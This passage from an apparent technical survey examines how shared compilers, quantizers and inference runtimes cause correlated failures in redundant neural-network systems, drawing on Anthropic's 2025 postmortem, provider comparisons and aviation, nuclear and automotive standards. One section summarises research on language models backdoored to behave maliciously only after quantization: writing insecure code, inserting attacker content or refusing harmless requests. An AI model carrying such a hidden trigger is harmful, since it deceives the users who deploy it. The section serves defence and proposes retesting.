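| MobileNetV3 | 26.5% | 73.1% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| EfficientNet B0 | 72.9% | 98.1% | 17.0% | 17.4% |

The table gives the share of labels that changed in Rane's experiment after 8-bit quantization with each tool's documented recipe. ResNet-50 changed least and EfficientNet most under all four tools. A team that used MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet as its two channels would have two damaged channels whichever tools it chose, and would gain more by replacing one with ResNet-50 than by changing tools. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on wildlife photographs from familiar cameras. After 8-bit quantization, DenseNet-121 lost 19 percentage points of accuracy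 with TensorFlow Lite and 8 with Core ML, while ResNet-50 lost almost nothing with either. An ordinary accuracy test would at least reveal damage on this scale.

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Wang and Bagci compressed eight language models with the same calibration text and recorded which of 16 tasks deteriorated first. Under pruning, which deletes weights, the order was nearly the same in every model, with a median correlation of about 0.92. Under GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, the median correlation was only 0.095. Using the same quantizer and calibration text therefore did not give different models the same weaknesses.

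That result is encouraging, but it comes from only six pairs of models and was measured on whole tasks, not individual questions. Wang and Bagci also found that compressed models lose facts with rare answers first. Quantized models showed this pattern too, although the correlation between how common an answer was and whether it survived was a modest 0.23. Two quantized models could therefore both fail to recall the capital of a little-known country, even if one is generally worse at arithmetic and the other at reading.

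*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), an older study of pruning, came close to measuring how many networks change their predictions together. It trained a population of networks and looked for images whose most common label across the population changed after pruning. On these images, pruning would have changed the result of a vote among the networks. But a close vote can change when only a few networks change their labels, so this criterion does not measure how many changed together.

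No published experiment seems to have counted how often the same quantization changes different networks' answers on the same inputs. *PSF-Med* (2026) made a similar count for medical models that answer questions about images, but it reworded the questions instead of quantizing the models. The correlation between two models' changed answers averaged 0.07, though it reached 0.43 for one pair. Suitable data for quantization may already exist, since Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, released the individual predictions of eight models at three precisions on identical questions.

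A count of changed labels should separate harmful changes from the rest. Of the roughly 320 labels that ONNX Runtime changed for ResNet-50, 114 went from right to wrong, 102 from wrong to right, and the others from one wrong label to another. Near ties between labels also make two networks more likely to give the same wrong label when both are wrong. In one of Rane's examples, the original network labelled a picture a golden retriever, with cocker spaniel a close second, and the quantized version reversed the two. A different network would probably also give these two breeds similar scores.

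### Quantization and the diversity of an ensemble

Quantization can also create diversity. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) built an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, from copies of a single network with differently rounded weights. With fewer bits, each copy performed worse on average but the copies disagreed more, which helped the ensemble. The best balance was at about 5 bits. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) combined a full-precision network with four networks quantized to 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The five agreed more often on ordinary images than on images altered by an attacker, so a system could refuse to answer when too few agreed.

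However, more disagreement does not always help a vote. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues asked small language models each mathematics question five times and took the most common answer. After 4-bit quantization, the average number of different answers from a Qwen model rose from 3.8 to 4.2, and the most common answer's share of the votes fell from 42% to 35%. On one set of school problems, the vote's accuracy fell from 40.5% to 24.5%. On a harder set, the quantized model was more accurate with a single answer (12.5%) than with a vote (9.5%). The correct answer was often among the five but did not win the vote.

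None of these experiments shows whether quantizing two separately trained networks makes their errors more or less alike. If both become less accurate mainly on rare cases, their errors could become more correlated while each network still looks acceptable when tested alone. If rounding affects each network's weights differently, the new errors could be largely unrelated. Testing this would require measuring the correlation between the networks' errors before and after quantization, which might be possible for small language models using Abbas and colleagues' predictions.

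### Models that misbehave only after quantization

An attacker can exploit the difference between a model and its quantized version. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a language model that appears harmless at full precision but behaves maliciously once quantized. The attacker could upload the full-precision version to a platform such as Hugging Face, where good benchmark scores would attract users. The harmful version would exist only on the machines of users who quantized the model.

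*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a more complex family of formats that many people use to run language models on their own computers. The attack worked on three popular models and nine GGUF data types. The quantized models wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker into their answers or refused harmless requests.

As with the backdoors that appear after compilation, tests of the original model can't rule this out. Whoever quantizes a model therefore has to repeat the safety tests on the quantized file, in the format and with the settings that will be used. A platform that scans only the uploaded version can't do this for the user. The tests also have to be repeated with each new calibration set, since changing the set can change several per cent of the labels a network assigns, even without an attacker.

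If redundant channels are derived from the same prepared model, one of them should keep the model in its original form, at full precision, although this takes more memory and time. The same precaution applies to compiler backdoors. Using a different GGUF format in the second channel might not protect against the attack, which has worked on many formats.

A small set of images can be enough to detect ordinary label changes in a quantized classifier. Rane selected the 200 images with the smallest margins in the original network, the near ties, and ran them through each converted version. All 40 versions that had changed at least 0.5% of labels on the main test set also changed the label of at least one of these 200 images. A set of 200 random images would have missed two of the 40. The quantized model still needs safety tests, because an attacker can plant behaviour unrelated to near ties.

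## Incidents in deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers can give the same input to a faulty and a working version and count the differences, but a company that serves a language model to the public may have little evidence of a fault except complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case in unusual detail. Three separate faults, one of them a compiler bug, made the company's Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

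### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's graphics cards and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers can use it through the company's own interface or a cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

The earliest fault was in request routing, not in a compiler or kernel. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers for a whole conversation. The error also affected some Bedrock and Vertex AI customers, though at far lower rates.

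On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. It is the clearest case in the postmortem of one runtime fault that damaged several models. The models come from one company and probably have a lot in common, so they are a weak test of diversity. Two of them would also be unlikely to insert the same Thai word at the same point, so comparing their answers should have exposed the problem.

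The compiler bug appeared at almost the same time, also on TPUs. Anthropic confirmed its effect only on Haiku 3.5, a small model, and rolled back the code that triggered it on 4 September. Users' reports about Opus 3, a larger and older model, were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic rolled back the code there too on 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code as a precaution.

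Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident log from those weeks, has fewer qualifications than the later account. On 9 September it listed both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected by one bug. Anthropic had then counted only two of the three faults, so it may have attributed some of the damage from the TPU configuration to the compiler bug. In the later account, which is probably more reliable, one model is confirmed as affected, a second was likely affected and a third was possibly affected.

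### How the compiler dropped the best token

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic also uses top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99.

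The software therefore has to find the largest probabilities, an operation called top-k. This is slow on a TPU, partly because each Claude model occupies dozens of chips that have to coordinate the sorting. Anthropic used an approximate version, which is much faster but can make mistakes among the least probable tokens. That should hardly matter, because the software rarely picks those tokens.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed precision. The models computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processors work natively in 32 bits. By default, the XLA compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two operations that had to agree on the most probable token could use slightly different numbers.

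Mixing numerical precisions can make the most likely token disappear. In an invented example, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400, which both round to about 0.4004 in bf16. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits, it gets 0.401. If another then keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least 0.401, it keeps none, because the highest is about 0.4004.

XLA behaved as documented, so the difference was not a compiler fault. It still caused damage because Anthropic's code relied on two computations giving exactly the same result. In an image classifier, rounding can decide a near tie between two labels, but here it could remove the best answer.

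On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that corrected the mismatch, and it removed the workaround as no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version of approximate top-k returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could go missing again. Anthropic sent Google's XLA engineers a short program that reproduced the problem, though the program gave correct results on a CPU.

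For redundancy, where this bug occurred matters more than its details. It affected a step that runs after the network has produced its output and that nearly every language model needs. Using different architectures would give little protection at this step, just as it would against a faulty image-resizing step before the network runs. The bug's dependence on batch size helps somewhat, since two channels may be handling different numbers of requests at any moment.

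The wrong answers would be most likely to match on a yes-or-no question. If "yes" is correct and both models rank it highest, losing that token makes both output "no", and a voter would accept the result as unanimous.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed it

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the model by hand, and a small group of users received it first. These checks did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It may produce a strange word in the middle of a solution and still reach the right answer, which a benchmark that scores only the final answer would count as a success.

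Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Benchmarks need to be very large to reveal a small loss of accuracy. The research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 198 science questions with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A fault that spoiled one answer in 200 would lower such a score by about half a point, which is too little to notice.

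The bug was also hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The result depended on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, presumably because the compiler then arranged the surrounding code differently. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so examples of the failure were harder to find.

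The overlap with the other two faults made diagnosis harder still. According to Anthropic, the bugs caused "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so the complaints pointed to no single cause. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use. It also replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation, which had become fast enough, and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision. These changes avoid the faulty code but are slightly less efficient. They do not protect other XLA users who still call the approximate version, so Anthropic also worked with Google's engineers on a compiler fix.

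### One model at many companies

Once a developer releases a model's weights, dozens of companies may offer to run it. They choose their own chips, engines and number formats, so customers can get different results from supposedly the same model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, received many complaints about tool calls, the structured messages a model generates to have another program search the web or run code. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each company and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service.

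One of its measures is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025 for two versions of the model:

| Company or engine | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
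| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

vLLM and SGLang are inference engines, not companies. For K2 0905, AtlasCloud, Together and two other companies all scored between 72% and 73%, very close to SGLang. They may have been running one of these engines, or they may simply have lacked the same safeguard. A customer who bought two channels from two of these companies might therefore have paid for two copies of one weakness. The scores can't prove this, because they don't show which requests failed.

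Moonshot also measures whether another company's service calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. The measure is the F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary calls into a single percentage. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service with K2 0905 averaged only 84%, because the model's output is partly random, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. Groq scored 69.5% even though all its tool calls followed the format, so a format check alone would not have detected the problem.

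vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer investigated the gap between vLLM and Moonshot's service. In the first test, K2 0905 on vLLM made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The engineer found three causes, none of them in a kernel:

- Before a model can reply, software has to arrange the conversation in the format that the model saw in training. The formatting code for K2 accepted a setting that adds a marker to open the model's turn, but did not list the setting by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a function lists, so it dropped this one without an error message. The model received a prompt that ended after the user's message, and often just continued the text.
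- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and K2's formatting code printed the list itself into the prompt, brackets and all.
- vLLM expected the identifier of every tool call to start with "functions". If the model wrote "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", vLLM discarded a call that was otherwise valid.

The engineer formatted the prompts separately and sent the finished text to vLLM. This removed most of the failures, confirming that the main problem was in the formatting step. After Moonshot corrected its formatting code, valid calls rose to 1,007. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools not included in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents these errors by restricting the model to tokens that match an available tool, a safeguard vLLM lacked at the time.

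vLLM dropped the setting silently, and it would have sent broken prompts to any model whose formatting code hid the setting in the same way, whatever the model's architecture. The engineer therefore also proposed changing vLLM to pass on standard settings even when a function does not list them.

An ignored setting can be harder to notice than a malformed tool call. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison reported on a comparison of companies serving gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. Each service answered the 30 questions of a mathematics competition 32 times. Six companies each had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure had 80%, or four fewer questions right. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested amount of reasoning, so the model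 always used a medium amount. After an update, Azure also scored 93.3%. Its earlier answers had looked normal, so the problem showed up only in the comparison.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, still found such differences in 2026 when it compared commercial services with its own installation of the official weights. On a test of tool calls with gpt-oss-120b, some services scored 22%, while the reference installation scored 37%. Some services running GLM-5.2 cut off the model's output before it had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored half the reference or less on a difficult science test. Large gaps are not inevitable, since most services running DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

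Quantization explains some of the variation. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b and found a gap of 12.5 percentage points on the same mathematics competition. It attributes the gap to faster versions that use an 8-bit format. The services may have accepted this loss of precision deliberately, whereas Azure's lower score was an accident.

Outputs that differ from a reference are not always worse. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five services running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found that three of them differed more from a 16-bit reference than the other two. Heavy quantization could explain this, but so could a harmless difference in how a service formats the conversation. Companies may not even run the same weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the speed, price and reliability of such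 services, and explicitly avoided claiming that services with the same model name use identical weights.

### A runtime effect is not a joint failure

Nearly all of the comparisons between companies keep the model fixed and change the runtime. They show that a runtime can seriously degrade a model. The missing experiment on joint errors would run different models on the same runtime and record a separate result for every request.

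In Moonshot's table, the results differ between K2 0905 and K2 Thinking. On the same day, DeepInfra's format errors affected none of the tool calls from K2 0905 but 13% of those from K2 Thinking. SGLang did much worse with K2 0905 than with K2 Thinking. A runtime that works badly with one model may therefore work well with a closely related one, although a company may also use different engines for different models.

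With vLLM, 24% of calls from K2 0905 and 13% of calls from K2 Thinking broke the format. If both models had called tools on the same requests, their failures could have coincided on between 0% and 13% of them. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be about 3%. Moonshot has published the test program and half of the requests, so someone could count the actual overlap. A program can detect and reject a malformed call, so even complete overlap would not necessarily produce an undetected failure.

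While preparing to serve the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, engineers at Fireworks AI found that several optimizations changed its numerical results, although they would have made no difference in exact arithmetic. They then saw the same kind of failure on the same software with Qwen3.5-MoE, which comes from a different developer, Alibaba. Observations of different developers' models on the same software are rare. Both models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts of the network. This design has many places where an optimization can change the rounding.

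This is good evidence that separately developed models can contain the same trigger. But the differences come from rounding, so they mostly affect near ties, which Kimi and Qwen will often have on different questions. Anthropic's configuration fault is stronger evidence of a shared runtime fault, since it affected three models and was clearly a mistake. However, Anthropic did not publish which requests failed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether two models would have failed on the same request.

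### Why a toolchain fault may be blamed on the model

According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users often can't tell a weakness in a model from a mistake in how someone runs it. Many of the poor benchmark scores users reported for Kimi came from unsuitable sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces suitable settings for its reasoning mode. Subtler differences between the companies running Kimi remained, and Moonshot learned how widespread the problem was only after testing many of those companies.

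People can also mistake a product change for a fault in the inference software. In April 2026, after a month of complaints that Claude had become worse at coding, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. The software that runs the models was unaffected. To a user, the problems would have looked much like those of the previous summer.

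Random variation makes both mistakes easier to make. Thinking Machines notes that commercial language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so one bad answer proves very little. Comparing two installations may not reveal the cause either. The blogger Durner found that security test results for gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between two installations, but these used different graphics cards as well as different software, so either could have caused the difference.

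A fault in a car, an aircraft, a medical device or a robot could be even harder to trace. Anthropic had complaints from many users, control over its own software and two other kinds of chip for comparison, whereas the maker of a safety camera may have only one kind of chip and a few reports of missed pedestrians. In the earlier example, a toolchain fault causes 1% of each channel's errors, so an investigator who blamed the network for every error in one channel would be right 99% of the time. The same fault causes 91% of the joint failures, but an investigator could miss it there too, because when both channels fail on the same dark or blurred picture, the picture seems to explain the failure.

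Running the recorded image through the network again might mislead an investigator. If the same device repeats the wrong answer, the problem looks like bad training. If an office computer gives the right answer, as a CPU did with Anthropic's test program, the investigator may suspect the camera or conclude that the failure can't be reproduced. A reliable diagnosis requires the original pixels, the exact compiled file and the same type of chip, so it isn't possible if the device saved only its decision whether to brake.

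A repair can also hide the toolchain fault that caused a failure. If such a fault makes a network miss pedestrians at dusk, engineers may retrain the network with more pictures taken at dusk. The new network has different weights, and the compiler may choose different kernels for it, so the fault may no longer appear on the original pictures. The engineers would then reasonably conclude that the training data had been the problem. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where the workaround for one problem hid a compiler bug for eight months. An accident database would probably list such a failure as a perception error, so a low count of toolchain faults there would be weak evidence that such faults are rare.

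## Toolchain diversity in aviation, nuclear and automotive practice

Aircraft designers had to decide how far to trust a shared compiler long before anyone used neural networks in safety systems. In one well-documented case, engineers chose different compilers for redundant channels on the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995. Its flight computers run ordinary programs, but the reasons for using different compilers, and the limits of doing so, also apply to compiled networks.

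### Three compilers in the Boeing 777

The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, meaning the pilots' controls send electrical signals instead of pulling cables. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three primary flight computers that calculate how far each control surface should move. Each computer contains three processing units, called lanes, for nine in total. Four simpler, mainly analog units then pass the commands to the actuators.

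The system checks commands in two stages. All three lanes of a computer calculate the same commands, but only one transmits them. If one lane produces a wrong command, the other two mark it as failed. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and sends out the middle value. If the three commands for the rudder are 2.00, 2.01 and 9.00 degrees, every computer sends 2.01. Taking the middle value suits numbers that differ slightly for harmless reasons, as the results of different compilers often do. It would not work for an image classifier, because labels such as "truck", "frog" and "ship" have no middle value.

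According to Palin, an engineer at the supplier, the flight software is written in Ada and runs on three different types of processor, each with its own compiler. Each flight computer has one lane for each type of processor. Bartley calls the nine lanes "identical", probably meaning in function rather than hardware.

Each of the 777's three computers uses a different compiler for each of its three lanes. If one compiler mishandles a rare calculation, the fault affects one lane in every computer, and the two healthy lanes outvote it, so all three computers keep working. If each computer instead used a single compiler, different from those in the other two, the fault would make all three lanes of one computer agree on the wrong command. The other two computers could correct it only while all three were running. Airlines may fly the 777 for one day with a computer out of service, and the remaining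 two would have no majority if they disagreed.

The nine lanes still share one source program. Boeing originally planned to have three separate teams write the software in three languages, C, Ada and PL/M, according to Pilgrim (2002) in *Boeing 777*. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) cites an unnamed source who said Boeing dropped the plan because the teams' repeated requests to clarify its specification caused delays. In *Re: naval systems*, a message to an online discussion group, Gillon (2002) attributes the late change to decisions by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Gillon worked on the project from before its launch until the aircraft entered service. Both explanations may be true.

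Whatever the reason, Boeing kept protection against faults in a compiler or processor but gave up protection against programming mistakes, which may matter. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites a study of more than 36,000 programs which found that using different languages made programs more diverse. The paper also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, whose two navigation units ran identical software on identical hardware. The backup shut down because of a numeric overflow, the active unit then shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. A second compiler would very probably not have helped, because the overflow came from the program's own instructions.

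Using several compilers also took extra work. Contractors had to produce Ada compilers for very different processors, and programmers complained that early versions generated slow code. One supplier told The Seattle Times that a simple assignment took 20 machine steps when it should have taken about three.

Boeing relied on testing as well as diversity to catch compiler faults. Pilgrim confirms that the supplier tested each module of the flight software as compiled machine code, so the software's safety did not depend on a correct compiler.

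Several problems during development and service affected parts of the system unrelated to the compilers. For months, the three flight computers crashed the data bus that connected them whenever they ran together. On several early test flights, the software shut down all rudder control because the rudder appeared to have moved about 2 degrees further than commanded. The programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex, and fixed the problem by widening the tolerance. Every lane used the same tolerance, so the error would have affected all nine.

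In August 2005, a 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia suffered what investigators called a significant upset. According to Johnson and Holloway, a software anomaly in the unit that measures the aircraft's motion let it use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The flight computers and autopilot then used the unit's output, and correct calculations on three processors can't correct a wrong input that all three receive.

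If the flight computers fail, the pilot can switch them off and send commands directly to the four analog units. The aircraft loses features such as protection against stalling, but it no longer depends on the Ada program or on any of its compilers. Two spoiler panels and a backup control for the tail also have mechanical connections. Neural networks rarely have an equivalent backup, because engineers tend to use them where no simple method works well.

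### Different computers on Airbus aircraft

Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the A380 has primary flight computers, which run the full set of functions, and simpler secondary computers that can take over. The two kinds have different processors, specifications and software, and even the tools that generate their code from the specifications are different.

Each computer also contains two channels, one that commands the control surfaces and one that monitors the first. If their results diverge too far, the computer disconnects its outputs and another takes over. With only two channels, the computer can't determine which one is wrong, so a false alarm disconnects a working computer. The aircraft can tolerate this loss because Airbus installs spare computers. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch, and one is enough.

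The two channels have similar hardware but different software. Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*, lists how their programmers produced it:

| Computer | Processor | Command channel | Monitoring channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A330/A340 primary | Intel 80386 | Assembly language | PL/M |
| A330/A340 secondary | Intel 80286 | Assembly language | Pascal |
| A380 primary | PowerPC 755 | Generated automatically | Written by hand |
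| A380 secondary | Sharc | Generated automatically | Written by hand |

In the A380, a fault in the automatic code generator would affect the command channel, but the monitoring channel should detect the discrepancy. A mistake in the specification could affect both channels of one computer. The secondary computers have their own specification, so they offer some protection against such a mistake, which the 777's three compilers do not. This design requires Airbus to write, test and maintain much more software.

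Traverse and colleagues also describe how diversity can be lost unintentionally. Airbus used to let the teams for the primary and secondary computers choose their electronic components independently. As the number of suppliers fell, the teams became more likely to pick the same part by chance, so they now agree in advance to pick different ones. Teams that choose neural network compilers independently face the same problem, because XLA, TVM and Triton can all use LLVM.

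Airbus deliberately uses some of the same parts in the code generators for its simulators and its flight computers. Traverse and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the simulation closer to the software that will fly. But if a shared part translates a symbol of the specification wrongly, the simulator and the aircraft will behave in the same wrong way, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Similarly, if a compiled network is tested against a reference implementation that calls the same kernel library, the test will not reveal an error that the library introduces into both.

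### How nuclear guidance treats shared software

Nuclear regulators start by asking what would still work if a shared fault occurred, rather than how likely the fault is. In 1994, Preckshot set out a method for the US regulator, the NRC, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*. An analyst divides the protection system into blocks, assumes that blocks with the same design fail together, and looks for accidents in which nothing else would protect the plant.

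The approach responds to the shift from analog systems to software. In older analog systems, common-mode failures usually came from slow processes such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that common-mode hardware failures are often spread out in time, which gives operators a chance to react. Identical software in identical channels, however, can fail in all of them at once.

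The NRC requires the applicant to examine each assumed common-mode failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function or a different function that can serve in its place. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the alternative, which may be a non-safety system if its quality is good enough.

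For the safety camera with two networks, an analyst would draw the shared runtime as a block in both channels and assume that it produces wrong outputs in both. The analyst would then ask, for each kind of accident, whether anything else would stop the car. A radar that can trigger the brakes without a neural network might be enough, but a third network on the same runtime would not be, however different its architecture. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require an estimate of how often the runtime fails, which the surveys of bug reports showed nobody has.

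Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity: human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment. Signal diversity, for example, means detecting the same emergency from different measurements, such as pressure and temperature. Development tools have no separate category. In the 1990s, choosing a different processor often meant using a different compiler, as on the 777. LLVM now generates code for many kinds of processor, so two very different chips can run code from the same compiler.

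The National Academies use "nameplate" diversity to describe digital systems from different vendors that perform the same function. For neural networks, vendor names are an especially poor guide to whether systems will fail independently. For example, the TensorFlow.js fault that damaged ResNet-20 appeared in Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

Later guidance has kept diversity as one of several options. The NRC published *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* in 2010. According to the US nuclear industry's association (NEI, 2021), a recent version of the NRC's review guidance gave plant operators three ways to remove a common-cause failure from further consideration, the first of which was to use diversity. Canada's regulator goes further for shutdown, requiring every nuclear power reactor to have two independent and diverse shutdown systems.

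An NRC study found that other industries use diversity against common-cause failure in ways mostly comparable to nuclear practice, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). This agreement shows that engineers take the problem seriously, but they may all have reached the same judgement without much data.

### Rating confidence in a tool

Using diverse tools limits the damage from a faulty one. Safety standards also govern how much a developer may rely on a tool, based mainly on whether someone would notice its mistakes.

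IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts offline tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running code. A T2 tool tests or checks the software, so its errors can hide a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can put a defect into the running code. A neural network converter, quantizer or compiler would normally be T3. The program that compares a compiled network with its source model would be T2, but it also deserves scrutiny because a bug in it could make every comparison pass.

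In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for a particular use. The strictest of its five levels applies to tools that could insert an error into the most critical software. But developers need to qualify a tool only if they use it to skip or reduce a required activity and don't check its output. Developers who test the compiled program thoroughly can therefore use an unqualified compiler. The 777's supplier tested its machine code on the same principle years before DO-330 existed.

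Developers often apply formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, to source code. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, note that Airbus analyses the executable for properties such as its longest running time, but that proofs of many other properties are feasible only on the source. Aviation rules accept such proofs if the developer can show that the properties also hold for the executable. Similarly, a proof that a trained network is robust would provide little assurance about the version running in an aircraft or car until someone had shown that conversion and compilation preserved the result.

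Under ISO 26262, the automotive functional safety standard, developers rate each use of a tool in two steps. They first rate the tool's impact as TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and as TI1 if it could not. For a TI2 tool, they then rate their confidence that other measures would prevent or detect the malfunction as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything lower). The two ratings determine the tool confidence level, from TCL1, which requires no qualification, to TCL3, which requires the most.

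Take a compiler that turns a pedestrian detector into code for a car's graphics processor. Suppose that it can select a wrong kernel for some array sizes and that the result looks like a normal label. The impact is TI2, because a missed pedestrian could lead to a crash. The confidence level then depends on what the team does with the compiled network:

| What the team does | Detection | Confidence level |
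|---|---|---|
| Tests only the source model | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Compares compiled and source outputs on a moderate set of images | TD2, if the team can justify it | TCL2 |
| Also tests every kernel at the sizes in use, against an independent reference | TD1, if the team can justify it | TCL1 |

The compiler is the same in all three rows. At TCL3, if the car's braking function has the highest safety rating, the standard strongly recommends validating the compiler or using one developed to a safety standard. At TCL1, the team may use the compiler without qualifying it.

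The standard sets no numerical limits for "high" or "medium", so the rating depends on judgement, but a calculation can show that a claimed rating is implausible. If a fault spoils one image in 100,000, a comparison on 10,000 random images has only a 9.5% chance of including a spoiled one, which is too low to justify high confidence in detecting that fault. The same test would almost certainly reveal a bad conversion that changes 4% of labels. Testing each kernel at the exact sizes in use could detect the rare fault more reliably, if the size triggers it.

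A team might claim TD1 for its compiler because the car has a second network, so the voter would detect an error that the compiler introduced into the first. That is reasonable if the second network uses a different toolchain. If both went through the same compiler, the argument is circular, because it relies on one of the compiler's outputs to reveal an error in another, and the voter would not detect the error on images where both networks fail in the same way. The tool rating alone is not enough, because ISO 26262 covers failures that affect several channels in a separate analysis of dependent failures, and the team has to list the shared compiler there as well.

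Neural networks also fit these rules less well than ordinary programs do. A flight-control module has written requirements, and a tester can work out the correct command for a given input. Nobody writes a requirement for the 300th output of a network's tenth layer. The only practical requirement is that the compiled layer match the source model within some tolerance, which somebody has to choose.

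### Standards for trained models and certified runtimes

Standards bodies have begun to address this problem. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, discusses AI in safety-related systems of all kinds. It offers advice but sets no requirements, and its publishers have since worked on a more detailed successor, TS 22440. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard. It includes a chapter on confidence in the frameworks and tools developers use to build AI models, which extends the approach of ISO 26262.

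The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model that will run on the aircraft. Its 2024 guidance asks applicants to document each conversion or optimization between the two and check how it affects the model's behaviour, so testing only the trained model would not be enough.

EUROCAE and SAE, two aviation standards bodies, have worked together on a more detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its drafts distinguish between exact and approximate replication of a trained model. The distinction resembles Chen and colleagues' standards for faithful compilation. Exact replication would rule out many ordinary optimizations, such as reordering a sum. Approximate replication permits them, but the developer must justify a tolerance and show that differences within it are safe.

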